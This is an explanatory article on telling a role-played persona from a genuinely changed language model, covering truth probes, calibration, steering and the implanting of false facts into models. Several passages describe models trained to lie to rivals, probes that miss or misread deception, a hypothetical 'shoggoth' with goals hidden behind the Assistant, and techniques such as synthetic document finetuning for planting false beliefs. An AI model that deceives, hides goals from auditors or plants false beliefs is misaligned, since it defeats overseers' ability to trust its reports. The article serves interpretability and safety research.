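# Telling a performed persona from a changed model using internal representations

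## What could change when a model speaks differently

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting what comes next, and can write in almost any voice. When a model's voice changes, it may be performing a character while its knowledge stays the same, or it may have come to treat different things as true or worth pursuing. Researchers who study models' internals want to know which of these has happened.

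Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, gave models a written description of Charles Darwin in about 1882 as a careful, modest Victorian naturalist who is strong on geology and natural selection, knows nothing of DNA or any later science, and never breaks character. A model playing this Darwin denies all knowledge of DNA and readily asserts that species change through natural selection. The assertion is not very informative, since the model would say the same in its ordinary voice. The denial is harder to interpret because the same model, unaltered, will explain the double helix on request when it isn't given the description.

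### The parts of a language model

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens w₁ to wₙ, it computes a probability for every possible next token, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model has a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Each layer adds to a running total, the residual stream, and the final total determines the probabilities. Some properties vary along a line, or direction, in the space of these numbers. If true and false statements differ along a direction, a simple classifier (a truth probe) can detect the difference.

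Training sets a model's weights, which stay fixed during a conversation. The model computes its activations afresh from those weights and the text in front of it, called the prompt. The description of Darwin was a system prompt, which comes before anything the user writes. A prompt can therefore change the activations but not the weights. Training changes the weights, and through them the activations of every later conversation.

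Developers first pre-train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, they use dialogues between a user and an assistant to adjust the model's weights so that the replies they prefer become more likely. Fine-tuning is the general term for further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Its effects can spread well beyond those examples. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to behave harmfully on unrelated subjects.

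### Four possibilities

At least four different things could lie behind a denial like Darwin's.

- The wording: the model produces the sentence a Victorian would produce, and what it computes about DNA is the same as before. The fact stays available for any answer that the part does not dictate.
- The temporary state: the context shifts the activations that carry the truth of the claim, so that for the length of the conversation the model computes as if the claim were false or unknown. A fresh conversation starts without the shift.
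- The readout: the model still represents the fact as true, but the path from that representation to the answer has changed, and the fact no longer reaches answers it would ordinarily reach.
- The stored beliefs or values: training has altered the weights, so that the model treats the claim as false, or favours different outcomes, even when no prompt asks for it.

These changes can occur together, and the line between wording and readout is a matter of degree. Any change in wording involves some change inside the model, because the activations produce the words. "Only the wording" means that the difference stays within the parts of the computation that determine manner and phrasing. The fourth possibility doesn't apply to the Darwin prompt, because the prompt leaves the weights unchanged. If someone had fine-tuned the model to be Darwin, all four would be possible.

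The text of an answer cannot show which change has occurred inside the model. *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) published by the AI company Anthropic, illustrates this with a hypothetical model that has learned to speak as two characters: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers then train the model to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to speak as a version of Alice who knows the results but lies about it, or it could learn to switch to Bob, who does not know them, whenever the Olympics come up. The user reads the same denial either way, but inside the model one would expect a concealed fact in the first case and a change of character in the second.

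Studies that pressure models in conversation have the same limit. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) argued with eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 over five well-established facts, using appeals to friendship and general scepticism instead of evidence. Some lines of conversation led models to give up the facts. Some of the older models eventually stated that the Earth is flat, while some newer ones held out longer. The study records what the models would endorse, and Sokol and colleagues state that it does not identify the internal mechanism.

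### Role-play and the persona selection model

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, start from the base model's task, which is to continue a text as its training data would. If the text opens with a description of a character, followed by dialogue, the most likely continuation is whatever that character would reply. A text predictor may deny knowing about DNA because its character would. A chatbot thus plays the part its prompt describes, and the part shifts as the conversation adds to the description.

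"Role-Play with Large Language Models" compares a model to an improvising actor, which it considers slightly more accurate than an actor who has studied a part in advance. In a game of twenty questions, a person commits to an object at the start, but a chatbot need not have picked one. It gives answers that fit its earlier answers, and if the user regenerates the final reveal, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. In the same way, the model maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and each new line narrows that range. On this view, it is "role-play all the way down," with no authentic voice beneath the characters.

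Shanahan and colleagues also sort a chatbot's false statements by whether the character is making things up, stating an error in good faith, or deceiving on purpose. A model whose training ended before the 2022 World Cup makes a good-faith error when it names France as the reigning champions. Regenerating the answer helps to separate these cases, because inventions vary a great deal between samples while good-faith errors hardly vary. A deceiver's answers may be just as consistent across samples, but they are liable to differ from one person to another. Darwin's denial fits this scheme badly, because the character is sincere but the model's weights hold the knowledge he lacks. The answer would probably be much the same every time, so resampling alone would class it as a good-faith error.

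The 2023 paper is limited to base models, and it warns that fine-tuning may blur the distinction between the simulator and its characters. It also takes no position on whether a model represents its characters internally, so it makes no prediction about activations.

The persona selection model goes further on both counts. According to Marks and colleagues, pre-training teaches a model to simulate many personas, based on real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly deal with. *Mask or Mind?*, a draft survey of role-play theories by Berger and Dung, describes this proposal as a mechanistic version of the earlier view, because it holds that internal representations of characters produce the behaviour. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) calls the Assistant a privileged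 persona, and *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) treats it as structurally distinct in both the model's internal representations and its behaviour.

The persona selection theory predicts that a training example pushes the Assistant towards the sort of character who would give that reply. This would explain why models fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds went on to state that the United States has 38 states: the training was evidence that the Assistant lives in the nineteenth century. The case is close to the Darwin one, except that here the weights have changed and no prompt mentions the period. It also complicates the fourth possibility, because training may have stored a default choice of character and left the model's knowledge of the present number of states intact. A lasting change in the weights therefore need not change what the model holds true.

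Marks and his co-authors cite a good deal of interpretability work in support of the theory, most of it showing that models after post-training reuse representations they formed in pre-training. They also caution that reused representations may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case current methods would make the theory look better supported than it is.

### Whether anything lies behind the Assistant

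The theory leaves open whether the Assistant accounts for everything the system does. It offers two opposite pictures of where the system's agency might lie, with agency meaning, roughly, having preferences about the future and acting to bring them about. In one, the network is a shoggoth, a tentacled alien wearing the Assistant as a mask. It has its own goals, plays the character for its own reasons and could in principle take the mask off. In the other, the network is like an operating system running a simulation, and the Assistant is a person inside the simulation. All the goals belong to that person, and the network has none of its own.

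The operating-system picture allows for small additions after post-training, such as a content filter between the simulation and the output. Such a filter changes the readout by blocking some of what the simulated person would say, but it leaves that person unchanged. In an intermediate view, training builds a simple mechanism that chooses among personas. If developers rewarded user engagement, this mechanism could keep switching to whichever character held the user's attention, and the system would pursue engagement even though none of its characters wanted it.

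The evidence is mixed on whether a model is a "shoggoth", with goals of its own behind the Assistant persona. Outside the chat format, post-trained models mostly continue text as base models do. Given a bare request for a poem about cats, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the sentence as part of a data file and wrote the rest of the file, which is not what one would expect from a model pursuing its own goals. But in another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to finish a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a task it prefers and one it strongly disprefers. It chose the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time, while its base model typically gave the two about equal odds over many variants. The Assistant's preference therefore affected text that was not in the Assistant's voice. A shoggoth that shares the Assistant's preferences would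 explain this, but so would the Assistant's traits leaking into everything the model writes, and Marks and colleagues do not think such observations settle the question. The answer is important for auditors because, if the shoggoth picture is right, a complete account of the Assistant's values could still miss the goals that matter.

### What "belief" means here

Saying that a model "believes" something raises an old dispute about what belief is. Dennett's *True Believers* describes one view in which having a belief is like having a virus, an objective internal matter, and another in which it is more like having style or talent, which is partly a matter of interpretation. Dennett's own proposal, the intentional stance, is to treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and see whether that predicts what it does.

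Research on personas mostly uses "belief" in this way. Sturgeon and colleagues use it as shorthand for three measurements taken together: what truth probes show for a statement, how often the model defends the statement under challenge, and how far it reasons from it. They do not claim that the model literally believes anything, and they acknowledge that the probes may track something related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. It also matters whether a belief is attributed to the persona or to the underlying model. The Darwin persona believes that nobody has heard of DNA, and measurements of activations are meant to show whether the underlying model represents the matter that way too.

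There is some evidence that the shorthand is useful. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested a range of models on 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, playing the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, the models responded to 16 differently worded questions and decisions. The paper then tested whether a single number per case, interpreted as a degree of belief and estimated from some of a model's answers, could predict the rest. It ranked outcomes correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons for the most capable models, but did much worse for weaker ones. The number also changed as a model reasoned, so a model can hold a belief within one conversation that it does not hold in general.

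Philosophers disagree about whether any of this counts as belief. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces the dispute to older disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that literal meaning requires certain intentions, which these systems cannot plausibly have. *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (Chalmers) attributes "quasi-beliefs" to an entity tied to the thread of a conversation. The answer depends largely on the theory of belief one starts from. *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (Schwitzgebel, 2022) contrasts the dominant view, that a belief is a stored representation, with the view that it is a set of dispositions. Looking for such a representation requires a standard for recognising one. *Standards for Belief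 Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes that it should be accurate, cohere with the model's other beliefs, work the same way across subjects, and be used by the model. Researchers can run the experiments without deciding whether models have beliefs, provided they don't treat the results as settling that question.

### Beliefs and values

*Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. In a model, a value is a lasting tendency to favour some outcomes or ways of acting over others. A belief and a value can concern the same thing, much as one person may believe what another fears or desires (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). They differ in what counts as failure, since a mismatch with the world makes a belief mistaken but leaves a desire merely unsatisfied.

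The model of choice that Smolin and Wilder use makes it easy to see how the two get confused. In simplified notation, the chance that a model takes an action is

logit Pr(action) = α + β [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

Here logit is the logarithm of the odds, z is the degree of belief, τ is the threshold above which acting is worthwhile, and α and β describe how closely the model follows the rule. The threshold depends on how bad the decision-maker considers each kind of error. If missing a case of kidney disease is twice as bad as an unnecessary test, τ is one third; if the two errors are equally bad, it is one half. A model that puts the chance of disease at 40% should order the test under the first weighting but not under the second, even though its belief is the same. Only the difference between the two logits enters the formula, so a shift in belief has exactly the same effect on the decision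 as an opposite shift in the threshold. Smolin and Wilder could separate the two because they asked for probabilities directly and wrote many of the thresholds into their instructions, whereas a value that comes from training acts as an unwritten threshold.

Changes in a model's values are hard to detect even from its internal representations. Truth probes are trained on statements with known answers, such as the capitals of countries, and most questions of value have no comparable answer key. A probe can score a sentence such as "lying to users is wrong", but a high score would show at most that the model represents the sentence as true. Plenty of people agree with that sentence and lie anyway. A model could likewise change how much weight it gives honesty when honesty conflicts with another goal, while the facts it represents stay the same. It could also give dangerous advice without any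 change in its values, for example if it has absorbed a false claim about a drug and is still trying to help the patient.

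## How a truth probe works and what its score means

To build a truth probe, researchers run true and false statements through a model, record an activation for each one, and find a direction that separates the two groups. They then test that direction on statements about other subjects. Marks and Tegmark developed the standard method on the Llama 2 models in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). Those models are long out of date, but Sturgeon and colleagues still train their persona probes on the same statements.

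### Statements and activations

Each dataset follows a single template, such as placing cities in countries, giving the meanings of Spanish words, or comparing numbers. True and false statements in a dataset share their wording and subject, so a classifier can't tell them apart by length or topic. The statements are also very easy, because researchers can only use a label to learn what the model represents if the model knows the answer. Some datasets insert "not" so that familiar word pairs are no longer a reliable sign of truth. For example, "Paris is not in France" is false, even though "Paris" and "France" often appear together.

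A ten-token statement in an 80-layer model yields 800 activations. Marks and Tegmark used patching to find which ones influence whether the model judges a statement true. They asked the model whether Chicago is in Canada, then repeated the run with one activation copied from the same sentence about Toronto. If the answer moved towards "TRUE", that activation had some influence. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the influential activations were at the city's name, the end of the statement, and the point where the model was about to answer. Marks and Tegmark used the activation at the full stop that ends the statement, at layer 15, because a model processes text from left to right and an activation can reflect the whole sentence only once the model reaches its end.

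Other studies read the model's activations at different tokens. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fill in "Yes" or "No" after a question and read at that word, so they can measure how a model represents an answer it would not have given. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, read at the last token of the prompt, just before the model outputs "TRUE" or "FALSE". A probe at that position may detect which word the model is about to output as well as whether the statement is true.

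### Fitting the direction

Let x be the activation for one statement, μ₊ the average activation over the true statements and μ₋ the average over the false ones. The simplest direction is the difference of means:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋

The raw score of a statement is s(x) = θ·x, which measures how far its activation lies along that direction. To turn the score into a number between 0 and 1, researchers apply the logistic function:

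p(x) = σ(θ·x), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A logistic probe uses the same final step but finds its direction by optimisation. Its score is s(x) = w·x + b, and the fitting procedure chooses w and b to minimise

Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ s(xᵢ))) + λ‖w‖²

where yᵢ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The first term penalises scores on the wrong side, and the second keeps the weights small. The penalty is needed because an activation contains thousands of numbers. Sturgeon and colleagues had 800 true and 800 false statements, and with so few examples many directions would separate them perfectly by luck. In either case the boundary between "true" and "false" is a flat surface, and the truth direction is the line perpendicular to it, as *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) defines it.

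The difference of means and a logistic probe can give different directions. Suppose the model also represents an unrelated property, such as how famous a city is, along a direction that partly overlaps with truth. Famous cities appear about equally often in true and false statements, so fame cancels out of the difference of means. A logistic probe tilts away from the fame direction to separate true from false statements more cleanly, so it may classify better but match the truth direction less closely.

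### Testing on new subjects

Researchers usually report how well a probe performs as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half:

AUC = P(s(true) > s(false)) + ½ P(s(true) = s(false))

Suppose three true statements score 2, 1 and −1, and three false ones score 0, −2 and −3 (invented numbers). The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one true and one false statement, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUC near 0 means that the probe ranks the statements almost perfectly in reverse, so the activations still hold information about the answer. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the AUC unchanged.

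A probe that works only on statements about cities may have learned something specific to cities rather than truth in general. In the larger Llama 2 models, Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on comparisons of numbers classified over 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. Later results were more mixed. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) cites a finding that probes trained on one dataset lost around 25% accuracy on unfamiliar data, while training on more than 40 datasets largely solved the problem. It proposes that models have several truth directions, some general and some specific to a subject. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) also reviews evidence that truth probes are more fragile than researchers first assumed. Probes for personas have to work on data very different from their training data, such as claims about Victorian physics after training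 on statements about capitals.

### The layer and the chat format

The right layer to probe depends on how much the model has to work out. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, set up a game in which a model holds a secret bit, 0 or 1, and must report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe could read the bit from Gemma-2-9B by layer 4 when the prompt stated it. When the model had to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached perfect accuracy only in deeper layers.

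Sturgeon and colleagues chose layers by training on all but one dataset and testing on the remaining one. On Llama 3.3 70B, the average AUC in this test rose and fell between 0.70 and 0.85 across layers 18 to 32. With that much variation, a researcher who picked the layer after seeing the results could find one that supports almost any conclusion. Showing the result at every layer, as Sturgeon and colleagues did for their main effects, is a reasonable safeguard.

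Chat formatting can also make a probe less reliable, because the training statements are plain text, while a chatbot receives text wrapped in special tokens that mark whose turn it is. When Sturgeon and colleagues tested their plain-text probe on chat-formatted statements, its AUC was 0.92 at layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 at layer 24 of Qwen 3 8B. At layers 24 to 30 of the Llama model, it did no better than chance. The chat-format persona results they report from layer 30 therefore deserve less weight than those from layer 56.

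The format also differs between model families. The marker that opens the assistant's turn takes several tokens in Llama and fewer in Gemma, so "three tokens before the answer" refers to a different kind of token in each, as Jayabahu points out.

Where the probe transfers to a new format, the format mainly adds a constant to the scores. Researchers can remove that constant by comparing statements in the same format. Sturgeon and colleagues pair falsehoods that people of the character's era believed, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether carries light, with falsehoods on the same topics that those people would have rejected. Taking the difference between the two sets' scores removes anything that shifts both equally.

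### From raw score to calibrated lift

A raw score has no natural unit, because its zero point and size depend on the layer, the fitting method and the format. To make scores comparable, one can look for a straight-line rescaling, z = a·s + c, that sends the average false statement to 0 and the average true statement to 1. If m_F and m_T are the average raw scores of false and true statements, this requires

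a·m_F + c = 0 and a·m_T + c = 1

Subtracting one equation from the other gives a = 1/(m_T − m_F), and it follows that c = −m_F/(m_T − m_F). Therefore

z = (s − m_F) / (m_T − m_F)

Suppose the false mean is −2 and the true mean is +3, so they are 5 apart. A raw score of −1.75 lies 0.25 above the false mean, which gives 0.25/5 = 0.05. A raw score of −0.6 lies 1.4 above it, which gives 1.4/5 = 0.28.

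The calibrated lift is the calibrated score after an intervention minus the score before it. If both statements in the example started at exactly −2, their lifts are 0.05 and 0.28. It helps to know the starting score as well as the lift, because a plausible falsehood can start well above 0. A statement that moves from 0.40 to 0.45 has the same lift as the first statement but is much closer to the average truth.

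A calibrated score of 0.28 means that the activation lies 28% of the way from the average falsehood to the average truth along one line, not that the model gives the statement a 28% chance of being true. Scores below 0 or above 1 are possible. The calibrated score also doesn't show how widely individual statements vary around those averages. If false statements typically fall within 2 raw points of their mean, a raw score of −0.6 is ordinary for a false statement.

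### When training turns the direction

The same statement produces a different activation after fine-tuning. Suppose the training moves the average true activation by δ₊ and the average false one by δ₋. The new difference of means is

θ′ = (μ₊ + δ₊) − (μ₋ + δ₋) = θ + (δ₊ − δ₋)

If both averages move by the same amount, the direction doesn't change and every score shifts by the same constant. If they move differently, the direction usually rotates. This could happen because training has changed how the model treats certain falsehoods, or for a more mundane reason, such as a new writing style that affects true and false sentences unequally. A direction fitted by logistic regression can rotate even when neither average moves, because it also depends on how other properties vary.

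The usual measure of rotation is the cosine between the old and new directions, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B models on answers written in a historical character's voice and found a cosine of about 0.97 at layer 30 and 0.82 at layer 56. For a version with emergent misalignment, they found 0.58 at layer 56, an angle of about 55 degrees. The direction therefore rotated more in the misaligned version at the same layer, but the difference is smaller than a comparison with the layer 30 figure would suggest.

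After a rotation, a researcher has to choose between a frozen probe and a native probe. A frozen probe is trained on the original model and reused unchanged, so it measures every model against the same direction. It misses any truth information that has moved off that direction, and if it also keeps the original calibration, a general shift in scores can look like a change in which statements the model represents as true. A native probe is retrained on the altered model, so it picks up the information along its new direction. This can hide the fact that the information moved, and the probe may learn a new property that happens to match the labels.

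Jayabahu shows that a retrained probe can be misleading. He gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of a system prompt that told it to deceive rivals, without changing its weights. A single frozen probe had AUCs of 0.875 to 1.000 on conversations with rivals. Probes retrained for each prompt, using only conversations with allies, had AUCs of 0.080 to 1.000, which made it look as if some prompts had inverted the model's representation of truth. For one prompt, both probes classified new ally conversations perfectly, but on the same rival conversations the retrained probe had an AUC of 0.080 and the frozen probe had an AUC of 0.986.

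The frozen probe can fail too. Jayabahu took a direction from the task in which the prompt states the bit and applied it to the task in which the model must infer the bit. The AUC fell as low as 0.282, while retrained probes reached 1.000. Ordinary post-training seems to harm the probe less. Du and colleagues found that a probe trained on a base model lost little accuracy on that model's post-trained versions.

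The choice of probe can greatly change the size of a result. Sturgeon and colleagues compared probes on Llama 3.3 70B after Open Character Training, a published method for giving a model a lasting character. They measured how much further the falsehoods of the character's era had moved towards "true" than the matched falsehoods had. At layer 56, the gap was 0.20 with the native probe and 0.04 with the frozen probe. When they kept the frozen direction but recalculated the true and false averages on the trained model, the gap was 0.39. All three gaps are positive, which supports the claim that something moved along the original truth direction. The size of the shift is much less certain than its sign, because the largest gap is almost ten times the smallest.

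### What else the score could be tracking

The main objection to truth probes is that they may detect something other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, retrained an early type of probe on a 30-billion-parameter Llama model. It classified about 82% of scientific statements correctly when they contained no negation, but only 37 to 41% of negated versions of such statements, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to 53 to 60%. The probe had learned something that matched truth in its training data but did not reliably match it in negated statements.

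More data can fix the problem with negation, but it is harder to ensure that a probe detects truth rather than something correlated with it. To label a training set, researchers need statements whose truth nobody disputes. Those statements are also commonly believed, easy to verify online and likely to appear in textbooks. A probe for any of these properties would do just as well on the test as a probe for truth. Researchers could distinguish these probes by using statements for which truth and these properties differ, but those statements are the hardest to label.

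Training a probe without truth labels does not help. Contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels, looks for a direction along which the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. But passing this test doesn't show that the direction represents truth. The property "true and commonly believed" also passes, because the probabilities that a statement has the property and that it lacks it must add up to 1. In Levinstein and Herrmann's trials, the method was right 50 to 57% of the time, and the direction it found usually just tracked whether a statement contained the word "not".

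Context also affects a probe's scores. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured how one sentence changes the probe's score for the next. For example, a sentence saying that a picture shows four children playing in water should raise the score for the claim that the children are wet. The scores generally moved in the right direction, but with probes trained on statements without context, random characters or an irrelevant sentence often moved the score about as far as a relevant sentence did. In one set of tests on Llama 2 7B, training with context reduced the effect of such irrelevant text to between 43 and 67% of the effect of a relevant sentence. A description of Darwin is a long piece of context, so we should expect it to move the scores somewhat whatever it contains.

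The most awkward alternative for research on role-play is that the probe follows the answer the model is supposed to give. Jayabahu built his game to isolate this case. In conversations with an ally, the true bit and the required answer are identical, so a probe trained on those conversations could be measuring either. With a rival, the required answer is the opposite of the truth, and the two AUCs have to add up to 1:

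AUC(required answer) = 1 − AUC(truth)

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a truth probe trained on ally conversations then had an average AUC of 0.006 on rival ones. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. This second probe had about twice as many training examples, including some labelled lies, and may have been reading a leftover copy of the bit from the prompt. Even so, the truth was still available in the activations, so the near-zero score did not show that the model had stopped representing it or had learned to hide it.

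The same ambiguity affects ordinary assistants, because developers train them to answer truthfully. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* cites a study in which researchers told models to deceive and the probes tracked the instructed output. Lampinen and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for a "factuality" direction that reversed when they told a model it was opposite day.

### Controls, transfer and steering

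Some of these alternatives can be tested. To check whether truth probes only detect plausible text, Marks and Tegmark trained other probes to separate likely sentence endings from unlikely ones, using text that makes no factual claims. These probes did worse than chance at identifying true statements on datasets where the more probable statements tend to be false. The negated Spanish translations are an extreme case, with a correlation of −0.89 between a statement's probability and its truth. Probes trained on true and false statements did much better on such data, so they were not simply measuring how likely the text was. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

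The matched falsehoods that Sturgeon and colleagues use partly close that gap. Before any role-play, their truth probe gave the discarded beliefs of an era an average raw score of −1.10, the matched falsehoods −0.97, and claims that were true both then and now +0.41. Books must mention the aether far more often than most invented errors about light, and people once believed in it. If the probe mostly tracked what people say or used to believe, the discarded theories should have scored higher than the matched falsehoods, but they scored slightly lower. However, a probe for what people commonly believe today would produce the same pattern.

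To control for context, Sturgeon and colleagues replaced biographical facts about a character with neutral encyclopedia facts of similar length. On Llama 3.3 70B, the biographical facts produced a gap of 0.88 raw points between the discarded beliefs and the matched falsehoods, while the neutral facts produced a gap of 0.33 to 0.36. More than a third of the apparent persona effect would therefore have appeared without a persona, and only the remainder is evidence about role-play. On Qwen 3 8B, the neutral facts produced no such gap.

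Transfer tests check whether a probe relies on properties that correlate with truth only in its training data. The most useful tests deliberately break the correlation. For example, negation separates truth from familiar word pairs, and rival conversations separate it from required answers. Passing such a test rules out one alternative explanation for the probe's success. Transfer to another set of undisputed facts is weaker evidence, because the competing properties correlate with truth there too.

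None of this shows that the model uses the information the probe extracts. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the situation to a forecaster who gets all his advice from an uncle who is always wrong about the stock market. The forecaster can make excellent predictions by reversing the advice, but those predictions are not what the uncle believes. Similarly, a probe can extract a correct answer that plays no part in what the model does. Levinstein and Herrmann adopt three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses it, and it can be wrong.

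Causal steering tests for use. Marks and Tegmark added the truth direction to the activations of a false statement and observed whether the model now called it true. They measured the effect as

(D_steered − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

where D is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". The formula has the same form as the calibrated score, but it applies to the model's answers: 0 means that steering did nothing, and 1 means that the model treats the falsehood like a genuine truth. With training data that included negated statements, the difference-of-means direction reached 0.85 on the 13-billion-parameter model, while the logistic direction reached only 0.33 despite classifying about as well. Schouten and colleagues obtained a smaller effect on inference. Moving a premise towards "false" lowered the score of a conclusion that followed from it by up to about ten percentage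 points.

Steering along a direction can flip the model's answer even if the direction doesn't represent truth. In the same experiment, the direction for likely text classified truth badly but still reached 0.70. A direction that classifies truth accurately can also steer poorly. Jayabahu's most accurate probe direction made at most 2 of 1,000 lies truthful on the reward-trained Gemma model, at the layers and strengths he tried. Successful steering is evidence that the model uses a direction, but controls are needed to tell whether that direction stands for truth, common belief or the expected answer.

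### Representing what someone else believes

Levinstein and Herrmann list "believed by person X" among the properties that a probe might pick up by mistake. Language models do appear to represent what people believe. Schouten and colleagues describe an experiment with short stories in which the main character's belief could differ from the facts. Linear probes could decode both the belief and the facts. In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) used control tasks to rule out chance correlations and found that representations of other people's beliefs improve with model size and fine-tuning. Changes to the prompt could disrupt these representations, but editing the activations corrected some of the models' wrong inferences about what people believed.

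A model that plays Darwin well has to keep track of what Darwin would accept, so finding "Darwin thinks the aether is real" in its activations is not evidence that the model itself treats the aether as real. A truth probe may confuse what the character believes with what the model treats as true, because the speaker's beliefs match the truth in the statements used to train the probe. They differ only when the model plays a character with false beliefs.

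Sturgeon and colleagues tested for this confusion by training another probe to separate falsehoods the character would accept from those the character would reject. It was 95.2% accurate, and its direction had a cosine of −0.003 with the truth direction, as expected of two unrelated directions. The accuracy figure calls for some caution because the accepted falsehoods are real historical errors, while many of the rejected ones are fabrications. The probe may have learned to recognise that difference instead of the character's point of view.

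Scores along two perpendicular directions can still rise together if training pushes the same statements along both. For the models with Open Character Training, Sturgeon and colleagues therefore removed the acceptance direction from every activation. If e is that direction scaled to length 1, each activation x becomes x − (x·e)e. The gap between accepted and rejected falsehoods shrank to 61% of its original size on Llama 3.3 70B and 78% on Qwen 3 8B. Most of the shift in the truth reading must therefore have come from something other than this direction, although the model could also encode the character's beliefs along other directions that remained.

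## Implanted false facts and the three tests of belief depth

With a persona, nobody knows beforehand whether the model behind the character has changed. Researchers can get around this by changing a model on purpose. They pick a claim that the original model rejects, try to make the model accept it, and check which measurements respond. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false claims in *Believe It or Not*, and their results are the best available reference for what a changed belief looks like. The reference is imperfect because the experimenters still have to find out whether the model accepted the claims. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking this is essentially the same problem as finding out what an ordinary model believes, and that a trained-in belief could itself be role-play.

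Slocum and colleagues use three tests to measure belief depth, meaning how closely an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pre-training. The first tests generality, which is whether the model uses the claim in tasks and reasoning only indirectly related to it. The second tests robustness, which is whether the claim survives the model's own scrutiny and other people's objections. The third compares the model's internal representation of the claim with its representations of true statements.

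### Four classes of false fact

Some falsehoods contradict almost everything a model has read on a subject, and others contradict nothing. Slocum and colleagues sorted their claims accordingly.

- Egregious claims conflict with basic knowledge. In one, gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. In another, bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.
- Subtle claims sound plausible but are technically wrong, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air.
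- Claims about events before the model's knowledge cutoff contradict specific reports in its training data. One states that Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in 2022, when they in fact rejected it.
- Claims about events after the cutoff have no contrary evidence in the training data. One states that the United States abandoned the tariffs announced in April 2025 within days and never imposed them.

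The baking claim belongs to the egregious class because its full version has professional bakers using frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract, as well as the wrong oven temperature, which might seem too mild on its own. Each claim comes with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. The description settles questions that a single sentence would leave open, such as whether a different law of gravity would change the length of the year.

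### Three ways to implant a claim

The simplest method is prompting. For each claim, Slocum and colleagues had Claude write 20 system prompts that were as convincing as possible, and kept the most effective one.

Mechanistic editing changes the weights directly. The researchers used AlphaEdit, which treats a weight matrix in one layer as a lookup table that maps a subject to a fact about it. AlphaEdit recalculates the matrix so that "the optimal temperature for cake baking" maps to 450°F, and restricts the change to keep a large body of other facts intact. Each edit covers one short sentence, so the researchers had to break every description into separate claims.

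The third method is synthetic document finetuning. A language model lists kinds of document in which the claim could appear, such as textbooks and news articles, then drafts and revises thousands of these documents. For each claim, Slocum and colleagues mixed 40,000 such documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict the text, as in pre-training. Each synthetic document started with a fixed tag that the model did not have to predict. A model trained without the tag and the web pages tended to bring up the claim in answers to unrelated questions.

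### Using the claim and defending it

A model that has only learned to repeat "450°F" should fail on tasks that don't ask about oven temperatures. To test generality, Slocum and colleagues requested outputs such as code for a smart oven or a web page with a baking recipe. They also asked about heat safety in commercial bakery kitchens, and for a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. Another model classified each answer as fitting the false world or the real one, and the researchers discarded unclear answers.

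Prompted models and models trained on documents both did well, although practical tasks were harder for the egregious claims. Mechanistic editing did badly throughout. It often implanted one aspect of a story without the rest, and more edits per claim did not reliably help. When the researchers held the number of documents constant, more varied documents made little difference to performance on direct questions but greatly improved it on indirect ones. A correct-sounding answer to a direct question is therefore weak evidence of deep belief. Passing most of the generality tests also does not show that the weights have changed, because a good system prompt was enough to pass them.

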